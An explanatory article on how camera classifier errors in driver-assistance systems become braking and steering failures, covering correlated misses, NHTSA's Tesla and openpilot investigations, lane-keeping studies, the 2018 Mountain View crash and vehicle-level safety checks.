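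How long a limit given in frames lasts depends on the frame rate. Elsewhere in their calculation, Salvi and colleagues assume 40 km/h and 10 frames a second. If these values also apply to the fourteen misses, the run lasts 1.4 seconds and the car travels almost 16 metres. Braking to a stop from that speed at 6 m/s² takes 10 metres. At 30 frames a second, fourteen misses would last less than half a second.

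The five frames after the tracker drops the car also provide less margin than they seem to, because a tracker that needs three detections to accept a new object would not accept the car again after a single detection in the last frame. Engineers could let the tracker hold objects for longer, but it would then hold false ones for longer too. A shadow misclassified as a vehicle would stay on the list for almost a second after the classifier stopped reporting it.

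How likely are fourteen misses in a row? Suppose the classifier misses the stopped car in 10 percent of frames. If each miss is independent of the one before, the probability that fourteen given frames are all misses is

$$0.1^{14} = 10^{-14}$$

which anyone would accept. Now suppose that each miss is followed by another miss 90 percent of the time. The probability becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.9^{13} \approx 0.025$$

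or 2.5 percent. The classifier still misses the car in 10 percent of frames overall, provided that a miss follows only about 1.1 percent of detections. Its misses now come in runs of ten frames on average, separated by long stretches of correct detection.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average length of a run | Probability of fourteen misses in fourteen frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 0.000000000001% |
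| 50% | 2 frames | 0.001% |
| 70% | 3.3 frames | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 2.5% |
| 95% | 20 frames | 5.1% |

A test on separate images would give a miss rate of 10 percent for every row of this table.

Misses by a camera in a moving car can't sensibly be treated as independent from frame to frame, because most of their causes last longer than one frame. Low sun is still there a thirtieth of a second later, and so is an unusual trailer that resembles nothing in the training data. A higher frame rate doesn't help much, since it supplies more images of nearly the same scene. The fixed 90 percent is only an illustration. A familiar object usually becomes easier to detect as it gets closer, so a run of misses is likely to end sooner than that figure implies, but the run may not end at all if the network has no class for the object.

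The figures of Salvi and colleagues depend heavily on the choice of assumption. They ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available detector, on images from the driving data set BDD100K and calculated a rate of hazardous misses of about 23 percent per frame. This rate includes an allowance for sampling error and excludes two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable. They then assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres and that every miss leads to a crash, even if it lasts a single frame. The result is $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per frame, or one crash every 2.2 kilometres.

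The assumption that every miss causes a crash is conservative, since it ignores the tracker described above. If a crash instead requires fourteen misses in a row, each with an independent 23 percent chance, its probability falls to roughly one in a billion per stopped car. The measured miss rate is therefore compatible with crash rates ranging from nearly one in four stopped cars to almost none. Only tests on video, which record how long the misses last, can narrow this range.

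### False alarms and the braking threshold

A classifier with a false alarm rate of one per million frames raises a false alarm about every nine hours of driving, because a camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour. If the car braked for each false alarm, someone who drives for an hour a day would experience this about forty times a year.

Requiring several detections in a row before braking works well against false alarms that flicker on and off, but not against those caused by a shadow that stays in view. Suppose that each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, as with the misses above. The same one-in-a-million rate then produces one run of false alarms about every 93 hours. Requiring five consecutive detections eliminates only a third of these runs. It also delays braking for real obstacles by four frames, so a car that had just enough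 distance to stop would instead hit the obstacle at 24 km/h.

Engineers can also set the car to brake later. To stop from 100 km/h at 6 m/s², the car has to begin full braking at a time to collision of 2.3 seconds. If it waits until 1.5 seconds, the tracker has 24 more frames in which to reject a false object, but the car hits a real one at 59 km/h. The trade-off between rejecting false objects and stopping in time is milder at 50 km/h, because the car can wait until a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and still stop.

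Another reason to brake late, unrelated to the classifier, is that at high speed steering around an object takes less distance than stopping in front of it. Moving two metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about one second, or 28 metres at 100 km/h. A driver 50 metres behind a slow lorry may be about to change lanes, and hard braking at that moment would be a nuisance or even dangerous, even though the lorry is real and the software has measured its position and speed correctly.

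Some simple decision theory shows how much the right threshold depends on the driver. Let $p$ be the probability that the obstacle is real, $C_f$ the cost of needless braking and $C_m$ the cost of a collision. Let $q$ be the share of the system's misses that the driver fails to catch. Braking is worthwhile if its expected cost is lower than that of doing nothing, which is the case when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + q\,C_m}$$

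Suppose a collision is 100 times as harmful as needless braking. If nobody is watching the road, $q$ is 1 and the car should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds about 1 percent. If the driver catches 99 percent of the misses, $q$ is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

So a system that ignores many doubtful obstacles may suit an attentive driver but not one who has stopped watching. The formula also requires the true probability, which can differ greatly from a network's confidence.

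The software can use different thresholds for different responses. It can prepare the brakes or sound a warning on weak evidence, slow the car gently on somewhat better evidence, and brake fully only when the evidence is nearly conclusive. A false alarm in adaptive cruise control therefore tends to feel different from one in emergency braking, and the two can have different causes.

### Needless braking in Tesla cars

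The longest public record of false alarms concerns Tesla's adaptive cruise control. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, after owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that their cars had slowed abruptly on open roads. NHTSA's opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 vehicles.

NHTSA's investigation into unexpected braking covered 695,000 Tesla vehicles when the agency closed it on 29 June 2026. Reuters reported the closure on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Most of the figures below come from NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The count for May 2022 comes from a letter NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla requesting data.

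| Period | Reports to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | 99 |
| Up to 16 February 2022 | 314 |
| Up to 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| During 2024 | 45 |
| During 2025 | 19 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 |
| Total at closing | 1,182 |

The closing document's count for 16 February is 40 lower than the opening document's, and NHTSA does not explain the difference. The closing document also does not give separate figures for the rest of 2022 or for 2023. If all the figures cover the same kind of report, subtraction leaves about 360 reports for those twenty months.

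The closing document lists 25,731 reports from Tesla and about 25,900 from all sources, with duplicates removed. Fewer than one in twenty of these had reached NHTSA as a complaint.

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop, but the ranges drivers gave allow for anything from 1.5 to almost 9 m/s². NHTSA distinguishes this behaviour from emergency braking, which remains active whether or not cruise control is on and comes with audible and visual warnings. The agency has handled complaints about emergency braking in other investigations. *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 69 reports for one that closed in 2024.

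NHTSA closed the Tesla case because it saw a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It had identified no collisions, the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency also found that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. This is plausible for the typical case. If the car ahead slows at 3.4 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 4 metres in that time. A driver following much too closely would have less room and could still hit the car ahead, even though no such collisions are known.

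By the time NHTSA closed its investigation, reports of unexpected deceleration had become rare. Tesla had released two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Publicity may also explain part of the pattern in complaints, which NHTSA notes coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. NHTSA also states in the closing document that ending the investigation does not mean it found that no safety defect exists.

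The record contains two clues about the classifier. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, a known source of false obstacles. Tesla's data also partly matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Without radar, the software loses a direct measurement of closing speed and a second way to check whether anything is there.

But several errors could have caused the same braking. The network might have reported a shadow as a vehicle, or the software might have placed a real vehicle from the next lane in the car's own lane or misjudged the speed of a vehicle far ahead. NHTSA's closing document does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also does not give the distance driven with cruise control on, so nobody can convert the complaints into a rate per hour, kilometre or frame.

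The decline in complaints is just as hard to interpret, because either a better classifier or a higher threshold with the old classifier would reduce needless braking. The higher threshold would also make the car miss more real obstacles, but those misses would not show up in complaints about phantom braking. NHTSA describes the updates only as changes to programming that affects unexpected deceleration.

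### Openpilot and stopped vehicles

NHTSA is now investigating the opposite error in openpilot, open-source software that provides adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Comma.ai sells the devices that run it, and owners install them in cars they already have. The agency opened the investigation on 21 September 2026 and estimates that it covers 30,000 devices (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

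In each of the five crashes, a car with such a device struck a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured eleven others. NHTSA learned of them from mandatory crash reports, a consumer complaint and enquiries with the police. Lambert quotes the agency's early assessment that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

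The words "detected or responded" cover the entire path from the camera to the brakes. The network may have missed the vehicle, the tracker may have dropped it, or the software may have tracked it but braked too late or too gently. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), Comma.ai warns on its own website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair the cruise control's performance and that the system has built-in limits in hard braking. These two warnings concern different parts of the path.

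A braking limit can cause a crash even when the classifier makes no mistake. With a limit of 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 110 metres to stop. If it begins to brake 64 metres before a stopped vehicle, which would be early enough at 6 m/s², it hits the vehicle at about 65 km/h. Someone who looked only at the damage might conclude that the system had detected the vehicle half a second or a second too late.

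Modified software makes the cause even harder to find. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Infobae reports that the device was running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot. Other crashes in the investigation may also have involved modified versions. If the changes affected the network or the braking logic, such a crash is poor evidence of how the official software behaves.

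NHTSA has confirmed that Comma's self-driving kit was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but it does not yet have data verifying the kit's status in each one, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. Investigators cannot count on finding such data, because no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record crash data. The NTSB reported that finding after two fatal crashes in 2024 in which neither Ford's BlueCruise nor the driver braked for stationary vehicles (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

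The Tesla and openpilot records can't establish that false alarms are thousands of times more common than misses, though comparing them might suggest it. Drivers feel every false alarm that makes the car brake, but most misses leave no trace. A driver who sees a stopped car and brakes in time can't know whether the system would have braked, and so has nothing to report. Misses enter the public record mainly when the driver fails to catch them too.

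To attribute a crash to the classifier, investigators would need timestamped records of the network's output for each frame, the tracker's list of objects and the braking command. If the records show that the network never detected the stopped vehicle, that would suggest the network was at fault. If the network detected the vehicle in time but the braking command came late, the fault lies in a later stage of the system.

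## How missed lane markings become steering errors

Lane centring uses the classifier's output to steer in every frame, whereas emergency braking uses it only when a collision looks imminent. An error in the position of a lane line can therefore affect the steering within a fraction of a second. If the camera detects no lane markings, the software may have nothing to steer by, whereas detecting no obstacles usually means that there are none.

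### Four ways to find a line

Ordinary object detectors are poorly suited to lane markings because a box drawn around a line running from the bonnet to the horizon contains mostly asphalt. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) sort lane-detection networks into four families.

Segmentation networks label the image pixel by pixel, so they can trace a line of any shape, including shapes that no road marking has. Most of their computing time goes to background pixels, and additional software has to join the lane pixels into curves. Sato and Chen cite a reverse-engineering study that found such a network in the Tesla Model S.

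Row-wise classification reduces computation by assuming that lane lines run roughly lengthwise, so each line crosses each row of the image at one position. The network only has to pick that position. One such network processes more than 300 images a second, compared with 75 for a segmentation network of similar accuracy.

Curve-fitting networks output the coefficients of a curve, for example the four numbers $a$ to $d$ in

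$$y = ax^3 + bx^2 + cx + d$$

where $x$ is the position along the line and $y$ the position sideways. This takes so little computing that openpilot, which used the approach, could run on a device resembling a smartphone. The curves are always smooth, but they tend to be too straight, because most lane lines in the training data are straight.

Anchor-based networks start from a fixed set of straight candidate lines. For each candidate, they estimate how likely a lane line is to lie there and how far sideways that line is from the candidate.

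Segmentation and curve-fitting networks will probably fail differently where a lane marking has worn away. A segmentation network leaves a gap or labels a similar-looking tar seam as the marking. A curve-fitting network extends the line across the gap, which is helpful if the road continues as before but misleading if a bend begins there.

### From lines to steering torque

The software converts the lines from image positions to positions on the road, using the height and angle of the camera, and picks the nearest line on each side of the car. If these lines lie at $y_l(x)$ and $y_r(x)$ at a distance $x$ ahead, the lane centre is

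$$c(x) = \frac{y_l(x) + y_r(x)}{2}$$

The planner then draws a path from the car's current position and heading to this centre line, and a controller turns the path into a steering angle. Sato and Chen name two common types of controller, PID and model predictive control. A PID controller steers in proportion to the car's offset from the path, the accumulated offset and how fast the offset is changing. Model predictive control computes where different steering commands would take the car over the next moments and chooses the best command. An electric motor then applies torque to the steering, within limits on the torque and on how quickly it may rise.

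To follow a curve of radius $R$, a car with wheelbase $L$ has to turn its front wheels by roughly $L/R$ radians. With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a radius of 500 metres, this is only a third of a degree, or about 5 degrees at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15 to 1. If the system mistakenly commands the same angle on a straight road, the car leaves its lane as smoothly as it would follow the curve.

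Averaging the two lines reduces some errors. If the software places the left line 40 cm too far left and the right line correctly, the centre moves by only 20 cm. If it places both lines too far outwards by the same amount, the centre does not move. But if both lines are off by the same amount in the same direction, as when the camera has shifted in its mount, the path shifts by the full error.

### Unseen, wrong and misplaced lines

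| Error | What the software computes | What the car tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marking not seen | A lane based on the other line, the vehicle ahead or earlier frames, or no lane at all | Continues on its last path and may drift, or disengages |
| Wrong line followed | A complete lane in the wrong place | Steers smoothly out of its lane |
| Line seen but misplaced | The right lane, slightly shifted or turned | Drives off-centre or weaves |

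If the software detects only one lane line, it can keep the car at the same distance from that line. This relies on the lane staying the same width, so it fails when the lane widens at an exit. If the software detects neither line, it can follow the vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle stays in the lane.

A missed line can also lead the software to follow the wrong one. Sato and Chen describe a network that misses the left line of the car's own lane but detects the left line of the next lane over, which the software may mistake for the nearer one. If both lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the computed centre moves 1.75 metres to the left, and a car following it would be centred on the marking that the network missed. Software could reject this case fairly easily because a lane seven metres wide is implausible, but a wrong line half a metre from the correct one is much harder to reject.

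When the system follows a wrong line, nothing obvious would cause it to disengage, since it detects two clear lines and a consistent path. It is most likely to disengage when confidence is low. How safe that is depends on how attentive the driver is, because a car that stops steering in a bend continues straight.

Lane keeping that acts only near the edge of the lane is less affected by a missed marking. If the network does not detect the line, the system does not intervene, and a driver who is steering is no worse off than in a car without the system. A falsely detected line can still cause an unwanted tug at the wheel.

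### How long the margin lasts

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side. Suppose that it is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight road, that its heading is 1° off, and that nothing corrects this. It moves sideways at $30 \times \sin 1°$, or 0.52 metres per second, and its wheels reach the line after

$$t = \frac{0.85}{0.52} \approx 1.6\ \text{seconds}$$

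Driving straight on into a curve is worse, because the sideways distance grows with the square of the time. For a curve of radius $R$ and a margin $m$, the car reaches the line after

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{2Rm}}{v} = \frac{\sqrt{2 \times 500 \times 0.85}}{30} \approx 1.0\ \text{second}$$

if the radius is 500 metres. If the system does steer, but only enough for 80 percent of the curve, the margin lasts 2.2 seconds.

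A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would start steering just before the car reaches the line in the first case and half a second after it crosses in the second.

Both calculations assume that nothing corrects the error, but a working system would detect the drift in the following frames. It can also keep steering briefly after the lines vanish, because the camera captures the road ahead. If the last good frame showed both lines up to 60 metres away, the software has a path for the next two seconds. The danger comes from losses that outlast this path, and from errors that persist because the network makes the same mistake in every frame.

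### Lane keeping failures on public roads

Manufacturers rarely publish how their lane keeping performs, so Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it independently in *OpenLKA*. They fitted rental cars in Tampa, Florida, with Comma.ai devices that recorded video and the messages on each car's internal network but did not steer. Three drivers covered 323 hours in 19 models, using lane keeping whenever they could do so safely. Comma.ai users contributed another 66 hours, and the full dataset covers 62 models.

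Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, used these recordings to study failures. Their totals are lower (more than 200 hours from Florida and more than 80 from users), so they may have worked with a different version of the data. They measured lane deviation as

$$\frac{d_{\text{left}} + d_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

where the distances to the two lines count as negative to the left and positive to the right. With the left line 1.5 metres away and the right line 1.9 metres away, the car is 20 cm left of centre.

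A deviation of more than 0.25 metres counts as an anomaly, and one of more than 0.65 metres as a critical failure. At a deviation of 0.65 metres, a car 1.9 metres wide is within 8 cm of the line in a lane 3.35 metres wide, the nominal width in one of the data set's examples. The failure study also counts every disengagement as critical, which is harsh because an attentive driver can deal with a clear handover more easily than with a drift without warning.

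On nearly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre. The study sorts failures on other roads into perception, planning and control, and illustrates each with recordings.

Its main perception example is a road with white markings on white pavement. The car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, just as a large lorry was passing on the left, and the driver took over. In a lane 3.35 metres wide, a deviation of 0.8 metres would put the wheels of most cars on or over the line. Worn paint, spray, snow and low sun also made lines hard to detect. At ramps and merges, where a line ends, some cars stopped detecting it or detected a different one.

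In the planning example, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly as it drove through a merge, but it moved 0.4 metres to the left when the right-hand side of the lane changed, and its lane keeping later disengaged. A Ford Mach-E, by contrast, stayed in the middle of its lane where the road divided. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line is not changing, in this case the left one.

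This is a sensible design, but the comparison can't establish that Ford uses it, because a merge and a diverge are different tasks and the two cars were on different stretches of road. The data set's table of signals also lists no lane detection output for Ford, so the recordings don't show which lines the Mach-E's software detected.

In the control example, another Ioniq 5 entered a sharp left-hand bend and ran 1.2 metres wide to the right. The study tentatively attributes this to limits on steering torque or on how fast the steering angle may change. If so, even a perfect classifier would not have kept the car in its lane.

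Faded markings, low contrast and sharp bends were the most common conditions among the failures. In the paper that introduced the data set, poor visibility of the markings accounts for more than 60 percent of disengagements. These shares don't show how much each condition raises the risk of failure. If half of all failures happened on faded markings, faded markings would be linked to a higher failure rate only if cars spent less than half of their time on them. The Tampa team also deliberately chose difficult routes, so its results may not represent ordinary driving.

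The measurements of the car's position came from openpilot's vision model, which views the same road through the same windscreen as the car's camera. White paint on white concrete that confuses the car's camera may therefore also mislead openpilot. Wang and colleagues call the estimates "not perfectly exact" but report that the measured lane width stayed nearly constant and that changes in the measured position matched the car's sideways speed. Neither check would reveal a constant offset that moves both lines in the same direction. The driver's intervention suggests that the large deviation on the white road was real, but its size is less certain.

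### What the curve formula leaves out

The failure study reports that cars with lane keeping drift towards the outside of bends, and that the drift grows in proportion to the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the radius. The fitted line is

$$\hat{d} = -8.327\,\kappa + 0.214$$

in metres, and it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the points used ($R^2 = 0.673$).

The slope is much smaller than the description suggests. According to the study, the risk of deviation rises significantly once curvature exceeds 0.006 per metre (a radius of 167 metres). At that curvature, the slope term changes the predicted deviation by only 5 cm. The constant term is 21 cm, so the predicted deviation is 16 cm in a bend one way and 26 cm in a bend the other way. The slope term exceeds the constant only when the radius is below 39 metres.

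The study's examples show deviations of 0.4 to 1.2 metres. The slope alone would produce a 0.4-metre deviation only on a bend with a radius of 21 metres, as tight as a street corner. A 1.2-metre deviation would need a radius of 7 metres, close to the tightest turn a car can make. The fit uses points from around the middle of each bend, where the steering has had time to settle. The fit may well describe ordinary cornering, but it can't explain the large deviations.

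The constant is also odd. It is described in the study as a normal offset and might come from how the cars normally drive, but a device mounted slightly off-centre or at a slight angle on the windscreen would also produce a constant.

A second formula in the study is more informative about the large deviations. At constant speed, and if the road's banking does not change, the steering torque $T$ has to change at a rate of

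$$\frac{dT}{dt} \approx K_a\,v^3\,\frac{d\kappa}{dx}$$

where $K_a$ is the torque needed per unit of sideways acceleration and $d\kappa/dx$ is how quickly the bend tightens along the road. Two of the three factors of $v$ come from the sideways acceleration, and the third arises because a faster car reaches the tighter part sooner. Going from 80 to 100 km/h nearly doubles the required rate. When a bend demands more than the steering motor may deliver, the car falls behind and runs wide, and the deviation grows abruptly instead of in proportion.

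Human drivers in the data often moved towards the inside of the lane before a bend, which gave them more room to drift outwards. The lane keeping systems mostly stayed in the centre, so they could drift by only half the lane's spare width before leaving the lane.

### Worn, wet and temporary markings

A camera's ability to find a line depends more on the contrast between paint and road than on the paint alone. For example, a marking with a brightness of 200 in the image stands out clearly on asphalt with a brightness of 80. On pale concrete with a brightness of 170, it is only 18 percent brighter than the road, and a little wear or glare can remove the difference. Some road authorities therefore add a black stripe beside white markings on concrete. At night, detection depends mainly on retroreflectivity, the share of headlight light that the marking sends back towards the car. A film of water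 reduces it.

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined how 13 car models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda behave where lane markings are poor. They used 39,800 seconds (about eleven hours) of driving from the part of OpenLKA that collects difficult situations. They compared the lane status each car showed its driver with openpilot's confidence in the same lines.

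Openpilot's confidence was low in 8 percent of seconds with clear markings, 13 percent with faded ones, 18 percent with low-contrast ones and 24 percent where something covered the markings. But the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for speed, lighting, traffic and other conditions. Eleven hours on 89 routes is little data for separating the effect of worn markings from the effects of other features of neglected roads.

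The cars' own displays reacted inconsistently to faded markings. Hyundai's showed "not detected" 23 percent of the time on faded markings, compared with 14 percent on clear ones, and Honda's showed it 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent. Toyota's showed it less often on faded markings, 21 percent of the time compared with 31 percent on clear ones.

Reports of "not detected" can last much longer than a car takes to drift out of its lane. Hyundai's had a median length of 14 seconds on faded markings, and Honda's lasted 3 to 4 seconds in all conditions. The car may still steer correctly during this time, because the software may have one line or a vehicle to follow.

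A display that fails to report hard-to-detect markings is more worrying. There was no second-by-second record of whether the markings were detectable, so Yang and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model that treats the displayed status, openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering as three imperfect signs of it. They estimated that the displays reported the problem in only 47 percent of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. The display never changed in half of the episodes in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds.

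When the display showed a detected lane even though the system's confidence was low, drivers were steering 78 percent of the time. They were not steering during the other 22 percent, or about 47 seconds per hour of this difficult driving. In the three seconds after those moments, the car's sideways position varied about 60 percent more than when the display matched the system's confidence.

Both results call for caution. The statistical model assumes that the three signs go wrong independently, which is doubtful for two cameras facing the same sun. Openpilot's low confidence in the lines also does not prove that the car's own network had lost them. Part of the extra variation in sideways position may be noise, because openpilot measured that position during the same seconds when it was unsure of the lines.

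The study also shows how hard it is to diagnose a perception failure from outside the system. It interprets code 2 in Toyota's messages as "not detected" and finds code 0 only while lane keeping is inactive. The 2025 failure study used a scale with the same numbers but interpreted 2 as "blurred" and 0 as "not detected", without saying which makes the scale applied to. If it applied that scale to Toyotas, some of the cases it counted as perception failures may have been something else.

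The evidence on rain is weaker. On wet roads, the odds of a "not detected" report were 2.6 times as high, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 10. Simulation can repeat the same rain as often as needed. Yang and colleagues cite da Silva and others (2026), who connected a real camera and a lane segmentation program to a detailed vehicle model to study rain and fog.

There are no comparable figures for road works. The OpenLKA team lists construction zones among the situations it drove through but gives no separate results for them. The likely problem is too many lines, because temporary markings often run at an angle to the old ones, which may remain visible or leave a bright scar where workers ground them off. A driver can tell from the cones and signs which line applies, but a network that selects the clearest line may pick the old one, and the car then steers towards a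 closed lane.

### Mountain View, 2018

The best-documented case of a car following the wrong line happened on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California. A Tesla Model X was travelling south on a motorway using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The following account is from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

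An exit lane branched off to the left of the Tesla's lane. A gore, a paved triangle that vehicles are not supposed to enter, separated the two lanes. It widened from a point along its 192-metre length and ended at a concrete barrier with a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to soften an impact.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the attenuator | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 171 m | Autopilot turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore |
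| 3.9 | 114 m | The car is inside the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and begins to accelerate from 100 km/h |
| 0 | 0 m | The car hits the attenuator at 114 km/h |

The car gave no alert when it entered the gore. Cruise control accelerated the car toward 121 km/h, the speed the driver had set, because the vehicle it had been following had continued in the proper lane. Forward collision warning and emergency braking did not respond because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, not attenuators. The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died of his injuries.

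The right-hand line of the gore, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded over the first half of its length. The left-hand line was much clearer. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The NTSB could not determine the exact cause, but it concluded that the limitations of the vision software had led the car out of its lane. The sun was slightly to the left of the camera's view, but investigators who drove the route at the same time of day found only minor glare and could see the lines.

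The geometry makes it plausible that the software switched from following one line to following the other. The gore was 5.3 metres wide at the attenuator. If it widened evenly, its two edge lines were about 60 cm apart where the steering began, so a jump from one to the other would have looked like a small correction. Two seconds later the car was roughly midway between the two lines, where lane centring would place it if the software had mistaken the gore for a lane.

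The steering movement was gentle. With a wheelbase of about 3 metres and an assumed steering ratio of 15 to 1, turning the steering wheel 5.6 degrees puts the car on a curve with a radius of about 450 metres, an ordinary motorway bend. A limit on sudden steering would probably not have stopped the movement.

The car's records show that Autopilot had also steered left on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the crash site, though the records contain no GPS positions. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. On the day of the crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and a game was open on the driver's phone. The NTSB named the system's limitations and the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot in its finding of probable cause.

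At least five other vehicles had struck the attenuator at this gore in the three years before the Tesla crash. One of them had crushed it eleven days earlier, and the NTSB believes that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

An earlier crash suggests that the problem was not confined to Mountain View. In September 2017, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lane divider in Hayward, California, without injuring the driver, according to *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. IIHS's own test drives also suggested that lane markings could confuse the system.

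Tesla released a software update nine days before the Mountain View crash and tried thirteen times to send it to the car, but the connection was too poor. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the update was meant to improve recognition of poor and faded markings. It is unknown whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash.

California's road authority repainted the lines and added chevrons to the gore in July 2018. Tesla told the NTSB that chevrons would not have affected the software in the car at the time, but might help later versions distinguish a gore from a lane.

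## Checks between the classifier and the vehicle's controls

In Mountain View, a misread lane passed from the camera to the steering, and the car drove into the gore. Sämann and colleagues would call the misread lane an error and the drive into the gore a failure. In their account, measures at the level of the network, such as better training data, make errors rarer, while measures at the level of the vehicle try to keep the remaining errors from becoming failures. Five kinds of check can do this before the driver has to intervene.

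| Check | Input | Rule | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility test | Size, position and speed of a reported object or lane | Reject whatever physics or road design rules out | Accepted or rejected report | Missed objects, and errors that look normal |
| Confirmation over several frames | Detections from the last few frames | Accept an object that appears in, say, three of five frames | Confirmed object, slightly later | Errors that last |
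| Radar-camera fusion | Objects from both sensors | Require a report from one sensor, or from both | Combined list of objects | Conditions that affect both sensors |
| Monitor for unfamiliar input | The image, the network's output or the driving conditions | Raise an alarm if they differ too much from the training data | Alarm or rejected output | Familiar-looking input that the network gets wrong |
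| Reduced function or handover | Alarms and low confidence from the other checks | Limit the function or switch it off | Lower speed, a warning or manual driving | Errors that no other check has caught |

### Plausibility and repetition

Sämann and colleagues give the example of a network that reports pedestrians of impossible size, or in places where nobody could be. Software can test the size with simple geometry. If the road is flat and the camera sits at height $H$, an object whose box is $h$ pixels tall and ends $b$ pixels below the horizon has a real height of

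$$S = H\,\frac{h}{b}$$

With a camera 1.3 metres above the road and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away has a box 34 pixels tall. The bottom of the box is 26 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives the pedestrian's height as 1.7 metres. A box 120 pixels tall with its bottom edge at the same point would mean a pedestrian six metres tall, so the software can discard it.

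The test depends on knowing where the horizon is. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking, everything in the image moves up by about 17 pixels. Software that doesn't correct for this finds the real pedestrian's feet only 9 pixels below the assumed horizon and computes a height of about five metres. The test, which is meant to remove false alarms, then rejects a real pedestrian when the car is already braking.

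Even with a perfect horizon, the test can check only the objects and lanes the network detects, so it cannot catch a missed pedestrian, who has no box to measure. A life-size picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van and a wrong lane of ordinary width both pass the test.

Comparing frames can also reduce misses, because real objects don't vanish from an open road. A rule that accepts an object after three detections in five frames tolerates more missed frames than one that requires three detections in a row. If the network detects an object in 90 percent of frames and its misses are independent, it detects the object in all of three given frames 73 percent of the time, and in at least three of five frames 99 percent of the time. A false detection that appears in 5 percent of frames passes the three-of-five rule only about 0.1 percent of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent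 from frame to frame, and the rule fails when errors persist, as with the run of misses in the stopped-car example.

### Two sensors with a shared weakness

A second sensor can break up runs of missed detections if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of objects. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.01 percent of objects ($0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$), or 10 in 100,000.

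Now suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 objects are hard for both sensors, and that each sensor misses half of these. Each sensor also misses 500 of the 99,000 easy objects, so its overall miss rate is still 1 percent.

| | Objects | Missed by each sensor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Easy | 99,000 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 253 |

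The joint miss rate is 0.25 percent, 25 times the first estimate, even though the sensors still miss independently of each other within each row. In general, if $m_c$ and $m_r$ are the miss rates of camera and radar under given conditions, and a bar marks the average over all conditions,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \bar m_c\,\bar m_r + \operatorname{Cov}(m_c, m_r)$$

The covariance is positive if the two sensors tend to perform poorly in the same conditions. In the example, it contributes 0.24 of the 0.25 percent. It can also be negative, and then the pair does better than it would if the sensors failed independently. That possibility is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensor instead of using two cameras.

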